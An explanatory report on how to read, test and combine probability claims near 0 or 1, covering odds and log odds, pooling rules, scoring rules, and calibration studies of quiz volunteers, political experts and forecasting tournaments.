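# How to Interpret and Combine Probability Claims Near 0 or 1

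## What a probability near 0 or 1 says, and how it can be tested

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely someone thinks an event is. People usually write it as a percentage, where 0% means the event is impossible and 100% means it is certain. In this report, an extreme claim is one that gives a probability roughly below 2% or above 98%. Someone who makes an extreme claim is almost certain whether the event will happen. Engineers make such claims about accidents, and commentators make them about elections and wars.

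A reader with no special knowledge may have to settle on one probability for an event that one well-known person puts at 99% and several others put at 1%. Forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence are close to this case. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10–25%, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, at "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some people who give such numbers mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. A reader should first check which event each number refers to, since 99% for a broad event and 1% for a narrower one need not conflict. If the event is the same, the next step is to work out how much stronger a claim of 99.99% is than one of 99% or 20%.

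### Odds, evidence and Bayes' rule

Differences between probabilities near 0 or 1 are easier to see when they are written as odds instead of percentages. Odds are the probability for an event divided by the probability against it, so 99% is 99:1 and 99.99% is 9,999:1. Someone who says 99% expects one failure in a hundred such claims, compared with one in ten thousand for someone who says 99.99%.

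Odds also make it easy to see how evidence should change a belief. The prior odds usually come from the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers a disease that affects 0.1% of the population. A test for it is ten times as likely to come up positive in people who have the disease as in people who don't. A positive result raises the odds of disease from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%. Even after a positive result from this fairly good test, the patient is very probably healthy, because the disease is so rare. A second positive test of the same quality would raise the probability to about 9%, and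 a third to about 50%, but only if the tests err independently. Neyman warns that if one test tends to give a false positive wherever another does, counting both in full makes the probability too high. Counting the opinions of three experts in full causes the same problem if they have all read the same report.

Taking the natural logarithm of the odds gives log odds, which turn the multiplication into addition. In the example the patient starts at −6.9, the test adds 2.3, and the result is −4.6. Neyman describes log odds as units of the strength of evidence, and on that scale the top end of the percentage range stretches out:

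| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9:1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99:1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999:1 | 6.91 |
| 99.99% | 9,999:1 | 9.21 |

Probabilities below 50% mirror these with a minus sign, so 1% sits at −4.60.

Going from 50% to 99% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99, and going from 99% to 99.99% takes a further ratio of 101. Someone who starts at even odds therefore needs about twice as much evidence, measured on a log scale, to reach 99.99% as to reach 99%. A reader can test a claim of 99.99% by asking which observations, beyond those that justify 99%, are together about a hundred times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

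### Two ways of averaging

The choice of scale also matters when averaging several forecasts. The linear pool is the plain or weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights, forecasts of 0.1% and 50% average to about 25%.

The log-odds pool averages the forecasters' log odds and converts the result back into a probability. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their odds. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) shows that the pool gives about 3% for the same two forecasts.

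The right way to combine the numbers depends on where they came from. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the conditions. Averaging probabilities is correct when only one of the sources applies to the case and the reader doesn't know which. Averaging log odds is correct when, among other cases, both sources repeat the same evidence. If the two people started from the same prior and then saw separate, independent evidence, the reader should add up the evidence instead of averaging. People "extremize" an average, or push it toward 0 or 1, because the sources may have seen independent evidence.

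For moderate forecasts, the choice of method makes little difference. Tammet and colleagues combine forecasts of 30% and 80% and get 55% from the linear pool, 57% from the log-odds pool and 63% from adding up the evidence with a prior of 50%. With 0.1% and 50%, the three methods give 25%, 3% and 0.1%. The last figure is 0.1% because a person who started at 50% and still says 50% has learned nothing, which leaves only the other person's evidence. When one claim is extreme, the answer can therefore differ by a factor of 250, depending on an assumption about shared evidence that the forecasters seldom state.

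### Why nobody should claim exactly 0 or 1

Someone who starts with a probability of exactly 0 can't learn by Bayes' rule, because prior odds of 0 times any likelihood ratio remain 0. A probability of exactly 1 has the same problem. Its log odds are infinite, and Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that no finite amount of evidence gets a person there from an ordinary starting point. The problem also affects the log-odds pool, where one forecast of exactly 0% makes the pooled probability 0% whatever everyone else thinks.

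The statistician Dennis Lindley, in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, suggested that zero probabilities are in a sense unreasonable. He named the resulting advice Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. In the version on Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* page, the rule reserves 1 for what logic can show to be true and 0 for what logic can show to be false. Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Its probability can be one in a million, but someone who sets it to zero would have to keep it there even if astronauts returned with the cheese.

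Philosophers discuss a close relative of Cromwell's rule called "Regularity", and they don't all accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* entry sets out the main defence and the main objection. The defence is that someone who gives a possible event zero probability should regard as fair a bet that costs them $1,000 if the event happens and pays nothing if it doesn't, so they could lose but never win. The objection is that someone who spreads belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from 0 to 1, must give probability zero to the bias being exactly 0.5, and this doesn't seem incoherent. One reply is to allow infinitely small probabilities, but that has drawn objections too. The coin example is a difficulty for Regularity as a universal law, but it depends on a quantity with infinitely many possible values. Cromwell's rule holds up well for yes-or-no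 questions, such as whether a war breaks out or a rocket explodes.

People who say "100%" in conversation are usually rounding. Both 99.6% and 99.9999% round to 100%, but they correspond to odds of 249:1 and 999,999:1, so it is worth asking for the unrounded number.

### Calibration and scoring

No single outcome can show that a forecast of 99% was wrong. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on forecasting heavy rain, explains that if an event with a low forecast probability occurs, this only makes it less likely that the forecasting system is good, and if the event does not occur, the system may have been lucky. Judging the system therefore requires many cases.

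One can test probability claims over many cases by checking their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the things a calibrated person calls 90% likely, 90% occur. As Alexander (2017) notes in *Probability and Predictions*, someone well calibrated at 99% would be wrong 1% of the time. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats a weak form of calibration, in which only the overall average has to match, as a minimal "sanity check". By their own probabilities, forecasters should be sure of passing it in the long run, so a failure discredits the whole set of forecasts. Passing proves much less, because a forecaster who says 30% every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated but provides no information beyond the base rate.

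Scoring rules try to measure calibration and informativeness together by rewarding or penalizing each forecast once the outcome is known. The obvious rule, which pays a forecaster the probability she gave to the actual outcome, can encourage her to make a more extreme claim than she believes. In Neyman's example, a friend paid this way believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. She can expect 0.54 if she reports those probabilities and 0.70 if she claims to be 100% sure of sun. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to do best by stating their true beliefs. Two proper scoring rules dominate in practice.

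The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, written as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. If one forecaster gives an event a probability of 99%, another gives it 99.99%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier penalties are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but the second forecaster's logarithmic penalty is twice the first's, at 9.2 compared with 4.6.

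In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) argues for abandoning the score because it can favor a forecaster who calls a possible event impossible. If an event happens one time in ten, a forecaster who always says 0% gets a better average Brier score than one who always says 25% (0.100 against 0.1125, where lower is better). Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster who says 0% takes an infinite penalty the first time the event occurs. The Brier score has the same problem with rarer events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) gives a case where the true chance of an event is 0.1%, and a forecast of zero gets a better average Brier score than any forecast above 0.2%.

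Jewson's conclusion is too strong in general. The Brier score is proper, so an honest 10% would have beaten both forecasters in the example, and according to the earthquake paper, the score may suit uses where overconfidence does less damage. But the criticism holds for extreme claims, where the question is how badly wrong the overconfident person was.

The logarithmic score also has a practical weakness, because its penalties have no upper limit. One fix is to treat any probability below some floor as if it were the floor, but *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that this breaks the incentive to report honestly. With a floor of one in a thousand, the largest possible penalty is 6.9. A forecaster who believes an event is 99.95% likely receives that penalty for a miss whether they state 99.95% or 100%, and scores slightly better on every hit by stating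 100%. The floor therefore rewards overstated certainty in exactly the range where the score is supposed to distinguish one extreme claim from another.

### How many claims a test needs

Even with a good scoring rule, testing probabilities near 0 or 1 takes many claims. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 independent claims at 99% and really is right 99% of the time. The chance of no misses is 0.99^100, or 37%. The chance of exactly one miss is also 37%, and of exactly two, 18%. The remaining 8% is the chance of three or more, so about one in twelve forecasters this accurate would have a record that looks bad against the one miss expected on average.

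A clean record can make an overconfident forecaster look accurate. Someone whose 99% claims fail 2% of the time, twice the stated rate, still has a 13% chance of making 100 of them without a miss. An accurate forecaster has a 37% chance, so a clean record favors accuracy by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.8, which is weak evidence.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a formula for surgeons who report a series of operations with no deaths or complications. If something has not happened in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. The 3 is used because an event with probability 3/*n* would be absent from all *n* cases about 5% of the time. Applied to forecasts, the formula means that about 300 claims without a miss are needed to support 99%. If there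 is one miss, about 470 claims are needed.

Backing up a probability of 99.99% takes 30,000 claims without a miss. A person who made one claim a day would need ten months to back up 99% and 82 years to back up 99.99%. These figures assume that the claims are independent, and more claims are needed when they share sources of error. A hundred forecasts for a hundred towns in the path of one storm can all fail because of one error about its track, so they are closer to one test than to a hundred.

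Someone who gives 99.99% for a war or an extinction will never build up a record long enough to test that number, and the claim may concern an event that can happen only once. One easier check is to look at the same person's more modest claims, since about 30 without a miss are enough to support 90%. This helps identify people who are generally careless, but it is weak evidence that a person can tell 99% from 99.99%. The other approach is to assess people as a group by collecting near-certain claims from many of them on questions with known answers and counting how many were wrong.

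## Quiz answers given at odds of a million to one

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein made such a count in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). They ran five experiments in which volunteers answered factual questions and stated how sure they were of each answer. The first used general-knowledge questions in several formats and asked for confidence as a probability. According to *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people were wrong about 20% of the time when they were absolutely certain of an answer.

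A stated probability of 1.00 can be the result of rounding, so the researchers switched to odds, which let people distinguish between 100:1 and a million to one. In Experiment 2, 66 people were given 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they chose which cause kills more people in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. About 40% of their answers came with odds of 100:1 or more. Answers at 100:1 were right 73% of the time, when they should have been right 99% of the time. Of the 157 answers at 1,000,000:1, 90% were right and about 16 were wrong, although those odds implied only one error in a million answers.

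Perhaps the volunteers did not understand what such odds mean. In Experiment 3, a new group heard a 20-minute lecture on odds and calibration before judging the same pairs. The lecture made people more careful, and the share of answers given at odds of 100:1 or more fell to about 18%. Those answers were also more accurate, with 87% right at 100:1 and 96% right at a million to one, but both figures were still well below what the odds implied. Experiment 4 used two-choice general-knowledge questions instead of causes of death and found much the same pattern.

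### What the stated odds were worth

The table shows the percentage of answers that were right at each level of stated odds, with the earned odds (right answers divided by wrong answers) in brackets.

| Stated odds | Right if calibrated | Causes of death | Causes of death, after the lecture | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 53% (1.1:1) | 54% (1.2:1) | 53% (1.1:1) |
| 10:1 | 91% | 66% (1.9:1) | 76% (3.2:1) | 74% (2.8:1) |
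| 100:1 | 99% | 73% (2.7:1) | 87% (6.7:1) | 80% (4:1) |
| 1,000:1 | 99.9% | 81% (4.3:1) | 84% (5.3:1) | 88% (7.3:1) |
| 10,000:1 | 99.99% | 87% (6.7:1) | 92% (11.5:1) | 89% (8.1:1) |
| 100,000:1 | 99.999% | 85% (5.7:1) | 96% (24:1) | 92% (11.5:1) |
| 1,000,000:1 | 99.9999% | 90% (9:1) | 96% (24:1) | 94% (15.7:1) |

Higher stated odds carried some information, since answers given at a million to one were right more often than answers given at 100:1 in all three experiments. But the stated odds were 10,000 times higher, while the earned odds were only three or four times higher. Each extra zero in the stated odds went with an increase of about 35–40% in the earned odds. If someone moves from "a thousand to one" to "ten thousand to one", a reader who trusts these figures should raise their own odds slightly.

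Some cells are based on few answers. After the lecture, people gave only 47 answers at a million to one, and two were wrong. One more error would have cut the earned odds from about 24:1 to 15:1. The general-knowledge figure is more reliable because it comes from 360 answers, of which about 22 were wrong.

People who write down large numbers in a quiz may not mean them, so Experiment 5 attached money to the odds. The experimenters offered a game covering every answer to which a player had given odds of 50:1 or more. The player would pay $1 for each of those answers that was wrong. In return, for each answer covered, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones, and pay $1 if it was red. Someone whose 50:1 answers were calibrated would break even, and someone who was right more often than that would make a profit. Of the 387 answers in play, 46 were wrong,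 or 12%. Those wrong answers cost $46, while the expected payout from 387 draws was about $8. The people who accepted the game evidently believed their odds well enough to bet at 50:1, but the game didn't test whether anyone believed odds of a million to one.

### Deceptive questions

A small number of questions caused a large share of the confident errors. Fischhoff and colleagues called a question deceptive if it led most people to the wrong answer. On these questions about 73% of the answers at 50:1 or more were wrong, compared with 8–9% on the rest. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, give a typical example of a question that misleads: whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone gets it wrong, because the colder city is usually the more northerly one and here it isn't. (Rome is farther north.)

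The split is partly circular, because a question can be identified as deceptive in this sense only from people's answers. Someone facing a new question doesn't know which kind it is, so the error rate to expect depends on the share of confident answers that concern deceptive questions. About 15% of answers given at odds of 50:1 or more will be wrong if that share is a tenth, and about 41% if it is half.

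This matters for questions chosen because people disagree about them. People tend to agree when the usual clues are plentiful and point the same way, so a long-running dispute suggests that the clues conflict or mislead many people. I expect deceptive questions to be more common among disputed questions than in a general quiz, which would make the error rates in the table too low for disputed questions. If half of the people who are nearly certain say an event will happen and half say it won't, half of them are wrong, however well each of them does on other questions.

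Being wrong on a deceptive question doesn't prove that someone thought carelessly. Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, shows how to make a perfectly rational person look overconfident. She might give 80% to each claim in a set of which 80% are true. If a tester removes the true claims without telling her and asks again, she will still say 80%, though all the remaining claims are false. Dorst developed the argument in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), which examines when poor calibration is a sign of irrationality. A reader deciding how far to trust a stated 99% can leave that question open, because the claim is as likely to be false whether the error comes from the person's reasoning or from the choice of question.

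### Random error can look like overconfidence

Psychologists once had two well-supported findings that seemed to contradict each other. When they gave people evidence and compared the people's estimates with the correct probability, the estimates were too cautious. When they sorted people's answers by stated confidence and counted how many were right, people were too confident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data. They proposed that random error disturbs people's true judgments before they state them as numbers.

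Suppose, for example, that a forecaster considers 200 events. She correctly senses that 100 of them have a 90% chance of happening (odds of 9:1) and that the other 100 have a 10% chance (1:9). But when she puts numbers on these judgments, she states odds nine times too high half the time and nine times too low the other half. These errors are equal in size on the log-odds scale, so they cancel out on average.

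| True chance | Stated probability | Events | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 50 | 45 |
| 90% | 50% | 50 | 45 |
| 10% | 50% | 50 | 5 |
| 10% | 1.2% | 50 | 5 |

She looks overconfident if we sort the events by the probability she stated. Her 98.8% forecasts come true only 90% of the time, and the events she gave 1.2% happen 10% of the time. Her 50% forecasts are accurate, since 50 of those 100 events happen. She looks underconfident if we sort by the true chance, because she gave an average forecast of 74% to events with a 90% chance and 26% to those with a 10% chance. She also looks too cautious if we sort by outcome. Her forecasts for the events that happened averaged 70%, but would have averaged 82% without the errors in her judgments.

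Her 98.8% forecasts fail too often because only an upward error could produce them, not because she is biased toward certainty. This selection effect arises because anyone who picks out the most extreme numbers also picks out the largest errors in that direction.

The ends of the probability scale add to the problem. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that errors at the end of a scale can go in only one direction. Someone who means 95% may write 100%, but nobody can mean more than 100%. Some answers marked "certain" will therefore belong lower on the scale, so fewer than 100% will be right even if the underlying judgments are unbiased.

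The right way to sort the answers is by stated probability, as Fischhoff and colleagues did, because a reader sees the stated number and wants to know how often such answers are right. Random error may explain why answers given at 99% are right less than 99% of the time, but it doesn't make the stated number any more reliable. The cause does affect what can be done about it, because asking the same person again on another day, or asking many people, will cancel some random error but won't remove a bias that all the answers share.

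Random error alone probably doesn't explain the results. If people who said a million to one really felt odds of about 9:1, reporting error would have to have inflated their odds by a factor of more than 100,000. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) developed a way to separate random error from real overconfidence. They estimated how much overconfidence a perfectly calibrated person would appear to show because of random error, and found clearly more than that in a new study.

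Koriat and colleagues had 68 people answer one set of questions normally and then a second set after writing down every reason they could think of for and against each answer. The gap between average confidence and accuracy fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers at 90% and above. In a second experiment, listing a reason for the chosen answer did almost nothing, and only listing a reason against it improved calibration. It is hard to see how random slips in turning a feeling into a number could alone explain why the direction of the reasons mattered. The effect in the second experiment was modest, though, and the researchers dropped 11 of the 66 people asked for reasons against, because they had written only or mostly reasons in favor.

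Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, proposes a theory that fits this result. According to the theory, people are too certain because they neglect the ways they could be wrong, which are hard to consider in full when there are many. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Mannes and Moore had people estimate uncertain quantities and varied the penalty for guessing too high or too low. Someone who knows her estimate may be far off should move it well away from the side with the larger penalty. People moved theirs less than their actual knowledge warranted, so they acted as if they were too certain even when nobody asked them for a probability.

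### How the questions were chosen

Gigerenzer and colleagues offered another explanation. They argued that people learn fairly accurately how reliable a clue is in ordinary life. In West Germany at the time, for example, when only one of two large cities had a team in the top soccer league, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. Someone who relies on that clue and says "91%" will be calibrated on pairs of cities picked at random. But quiz writers like surprising answers, so they include too many pairs where the clue fails.

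To test this, they gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. The first had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. The second asked which of two cities had more inhabitants, for all 300 pairs from a random sample of 25 large West German cities. On the general-knowledge set, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 13.8 percentage points. On the city set, it was 0.9 points below accuracy. When the researchers picked out 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, the students were overconfident again, so the change of subject did not explain the difference.

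Critics replied that the random questions were easier, as the students got 72% of them right and only 53% of the selected ones. Juslin and colleagues examined this objection by reviewing 95 sets of selected questions and 35 sets of randomly sampled ones. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point. They then compared only hard sets, matched so that people got 65% right in each group. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones. Selection therefore has an effect beyond difficulty, but some overconfidence remained on hard, randomly sampled questions. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of what remained to random error and effects at the ends of the confidence scale. Harvey (1997) also concluded that some overconfidence persists after researchers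 fix the sampling problem.

We can learn little about extreme claims from these averages, because overconfidence at the top of the scale can cancel underconfidence at the bottom, as it did in Konstanz. Of the answers that students marked as 100% certain, 72.4% were right on the selected questions and 90.8% on the random ones. Random sampling removed about two-thirds of the errors, but about 9% of these answers were still wrong. Gigerenzer and colleagues allow for such errors in their own theory. They suppose that people say 100% when they think they remember the answer directly, and memory sometimes fails.

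Results also depend on the form of the question. In *Overconfidence*, Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) separated systematic overconfidence from the statistical effects of error. They found little systematic overconfidence on two-choice questions, but a lot when people gave a range that they were, say, 90% sure contained the right number. Forecasting a date or a death toll is more like giving a range than answering a two-choice question. None of these volunteers had the feedback that regular forecasters get, so their error rates may not apply to people who get it, or to experts.

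Warning the Konstanz students about overconfidence didn't change their confidence. Neither did offering a prize for the best performance, except that students who heard about the prize without the warning became more confident. The students were more realistic when the researchers asked them at the end how many of the answers they had marked as 100% certain were right. On average they said 93%, and the true figure across both sets was 88.8%. They had marked thousands of answers as certain, one at a time, yet expected about 7% of them to be wrong. Someone who hears a claim of 99.9% can similarly ask the speaker how many of a thousand claims made with that much confidence they would expect to be wrong.

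## Political experts who said "impossible" or "certain"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of confident claims by professionals. From 1984 to 2004 he collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people whose job was to comment or advise on political and economic trends. *The dismal performance* (2010) lists journalists, foreign policy specialists, economists and intelligence analysts among them. Tetlock asked them, for example, whether apartheid would end peacefully in South Africa and whether Quebec would secede from Canada. Most questions were about events one to five years ahead. He published the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*.

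According to *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of the book on Jason Collins's blog, each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome from 0 (impossible) to 10 (certain), and the three ratings had to add up to 10.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on "discrimination", which is high when an expert gives ratings near 10 to things that happen and near 0 to things that don't. An expert who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance would score well on calibration but badly on discrimination.

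In a New York Times review of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), Leonard Mlodinow reports that about 15% of the events to which experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. Rounding explains only a small part of this. On the 0-to-10 scale, an expert who meant 4% or 96% had to write 0 or 10, but calibrated experts would still have been wrong less than 5% of the time at each end. If "little or no chance" also included ratings of 1, the error rate there should have been around 10% at most. The sure things came true 73% of the time, which is also how often the quiz volunteers were right when they gave odds of 100:1 without training.

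"Sure thing" was a more informative claim than "impossible", even though it had the higher error rate. An outcome picked at random had odds of 1:2, because one of the three possible outcomes had to happen. Outcomes that experts called sure things had odds of 2.7:1, so that label was worth a likelihood ratio of about 5.4. Outcomes they gave little or no chance had odds of about 1:5.7, a ratio of only 2.8 in the other direction. These figures average over questions with very different base rates, but they give a sense of scale. Justifying a probability of 99% for a "sure thing" would have required a ratio of about 200.

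The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, but according to Collins's summary, their forecasts were barely more accurate than giving each outcome a 33% chance. They did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Neither longer experience nor forecasting within one's own field improved accuracy, and knowledge of a subject raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

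### Hedgehogs and foxes

Style of thinking did separate better forecasters from worse ones. Tetlock described two styles, using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it to every subject, like someone who explains all wars by the balance of military power. "Foxes" know many smaller things, distrust grand theories and piece together information that may conflict. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, so their better calibration didn't come simply from keeping every forecast near one in three.

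Relying on one big idea could lead experts to make extreme claims. Someone who judges everything by a single theory seldom comes across a reason why its conclusion might be wrong, and in the quiz experiments, writing down a reason against their answer made people better calibrated. Foxes are more likely to see the case for the opposite outcome without being asked.

Hedgehogs also held on to their claims for longer. Tetlock used Bayes' rule to calculate how far experts should have moved after a result surprised them. Foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way. If a surprise should lower an expert's probability from 90% to 50%, a typical fox would end up at about 66% and a typical hedgehog at about 82%. When a hedgehog still says 99% after several setbacks, that number barely reflects the setbacks. Readers also can't rely on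 an expert's own account of past successes, because many experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had given.

Media prominence is also a poor guide to accuracy. Tetlock and Gardner write that most experts on television are bold and confident, and that few are there because of proven forecasting skill. Their skill is telling a compelling story with conviction, which is presumably easier with one big idea than with ten qualified ones. In a talk published as *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, 2015), Tetlock said the correlation between telling a good explanatory story and forecasting accurately is "rather weak".

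Famous commentators also tend to avoid claims that anyone could check. They say something "could" or "might" happen, and people take those words to mean anything from about 10% to 85%. When Tetlock's co-author Dan Gardner invited well-known pundits to join a forecasting tournament, more than 90% declined, and the few who were willing wanted to be anonymous. Tetlock compares the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman with Bill Flack, a retired employee of the US Department of Agriculture in Nebraska. Flack put probabilities on about 300 questions about world events and has an excellent record. Friedman may be a better or worse forecaster than Flack, but his columns don't give the probabilities needed to compare them.

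### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

The study became famous for the joke that the average expert was about as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee. Tetlock used the joke himself but later tired of it, because people took it to mean that all expert forecasts are useless. In *Superforecasting* he objects that the average expert did little better than guessing on many of the questions, but not all. Experts beat chance most easily on forecasts one year ahead, and their accuracy fell close to chance only on forecasts three to five years ahead.

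Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues add, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, that the experts struggled to beat harder benchmarks than chance, namely well-informed people from other fields and a simple projection of base rates for matters such as changes of leader and economic indicators.

The same paper scores some longer forecasts that Tetlock had gathered. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Nobody could score the last of these forecasts until 2022. By then India, Pakistan and North Korea had become declared nuclear powers, and borders had changed in nine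 of the 40 cases.

| Subject | Forecasters | Said below 50%, but it happened | Said above 50%, but it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | Specialists | 18 of 792 (2%) | 15 of 66 (23%) |
| Nuclear status | Others | 65 of 1,711 (4%) | 37 of 83 (45%) |
| Borders | Specialists | 96 of 1,066 (9%) | 18 of 74 (24%) |
| Borders | Others | 214 of 2,238 (10%) | 41 of 151 (27%) |

Low forecasts were bound to do fairly well, since change was rare. Averaged over the three time spans, 8% of the nuclear events and 15% of the border changes happened. Even so, the nuclear specialists did much better than someone who always said "no", and made errors at about half the rate of the other forecasters. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that the science is further along for nuclear weapons than for border changes, because the engineering needed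 to build a bomb is much better defined than the causes of secession.

The nuclear specialists kept their lead even when the researchers counted only the hard cases, such as the countries that did acquire nuclear weapons and Iran, which came close. This weakens the objection that the questions were easy and the period was calm, although Tetlock and colleagues concede that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

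The table doesn't separate out the extreme claims. The scale moved in steps of 10 percentage points, and people were told to write 0 for anything closer to 0 than to 10%, so 65% of all the judgments, or about 4,200, were zeros. In all, 393 forecasts below 50% were for events that happened. Even if all of these had been zeros, the zeros would have failed only about 9% of the time. The true figure is probably well below that, because many of the 393 must have been forecasts of 10% to 40%. This looks better than the 15% in the main study, but the events were also rarer. The thousands of forecasts also covered only a dozen real changes, so they provide far less evidence than thousands of independent tests would.

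A zero for five years also means something different from a zero for 25. A person who believed the five-year risk was 4% had to write 0. If that risk stayed the same in each five-year period, the chance of at least one event in 25 years would be 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18%. Most forecasters who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more raised it for the longer periods by less than this formula gives. When someone says an event has almost no chance of happening, it helps to ask what period they mean.

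The 1997 group also gave probabilities for the use of nuclear weapons in combat. Specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons put it at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists got better scores. They would have got worse ones if there had been such an attack by 2007. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we see only one run of history and can't know whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without an attack is about 28%, so the absence of an attack favors a tiny risk over a 5% annual risk by a likelihood ratio of only about 3.6. A good score on a catastrophe that didn't happen is therefore weak support for a forecast near zero.

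### Forecasters who get quick feedback

Weather forecasters, by contrast, find out within a day or so whether it rained. The US National Weather Service has included probabilities of rain in its public forecasts since 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) described the results of American probability forecasting programs and concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

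Bridge players learn the result of a hand within minutes. In Gideon Keren's study *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), players estimated before each hand was played how likely the side that won the bidding was to take as many tricks as it had promised. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident.

As with the Konstanz students, good average calibration hid errors at the top of the scale in the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by the research agency of the US intelligence services. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analyzed 494,552 of the volunteers' individual forecasts, rather than the project's combined ones. These came from 2,860 people and covered 344 questions over three years. Questions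 stayed open for an average of 114 days, and participants could see their scores on a leaderboard. On average, they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by only about two percentage points.

Forecasters said they were absolutely certain in 7.8% of cases, and those forecasts came true 84% of the time, which is odds of only about 5:1. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, so a forecast made with 100% confidence was less likely to be right than one made with 95%.

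Timing was part of the reason. Forecasts above 95% were least accurate when people made them soon after a question opened, and Moore and colleagues compare these to a batter "swinging for the fences". The scoring may have encouraged this, because the tournament's Brier score penalizes a miss at 100% only about 11% more than a miss at 95%. The choice of questions probably mattered as well. The sponsor left out events that it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance, so anyone who was certain at the outset disagreed with the people who had chosen the question and had judged its outcome uncertain. Such questions resemble the deceptive ones in the quizzes.

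An hour of training in probability cut average overconfidence from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points among people who worked alone and from 2.8 to 0.7 among people who worked in teams. But in all four groups, accuracy still dropped for forecasts near 100%. Forecasters with three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as those with one, and people who rated themselves as more expert on a question did not do reliably better on it.

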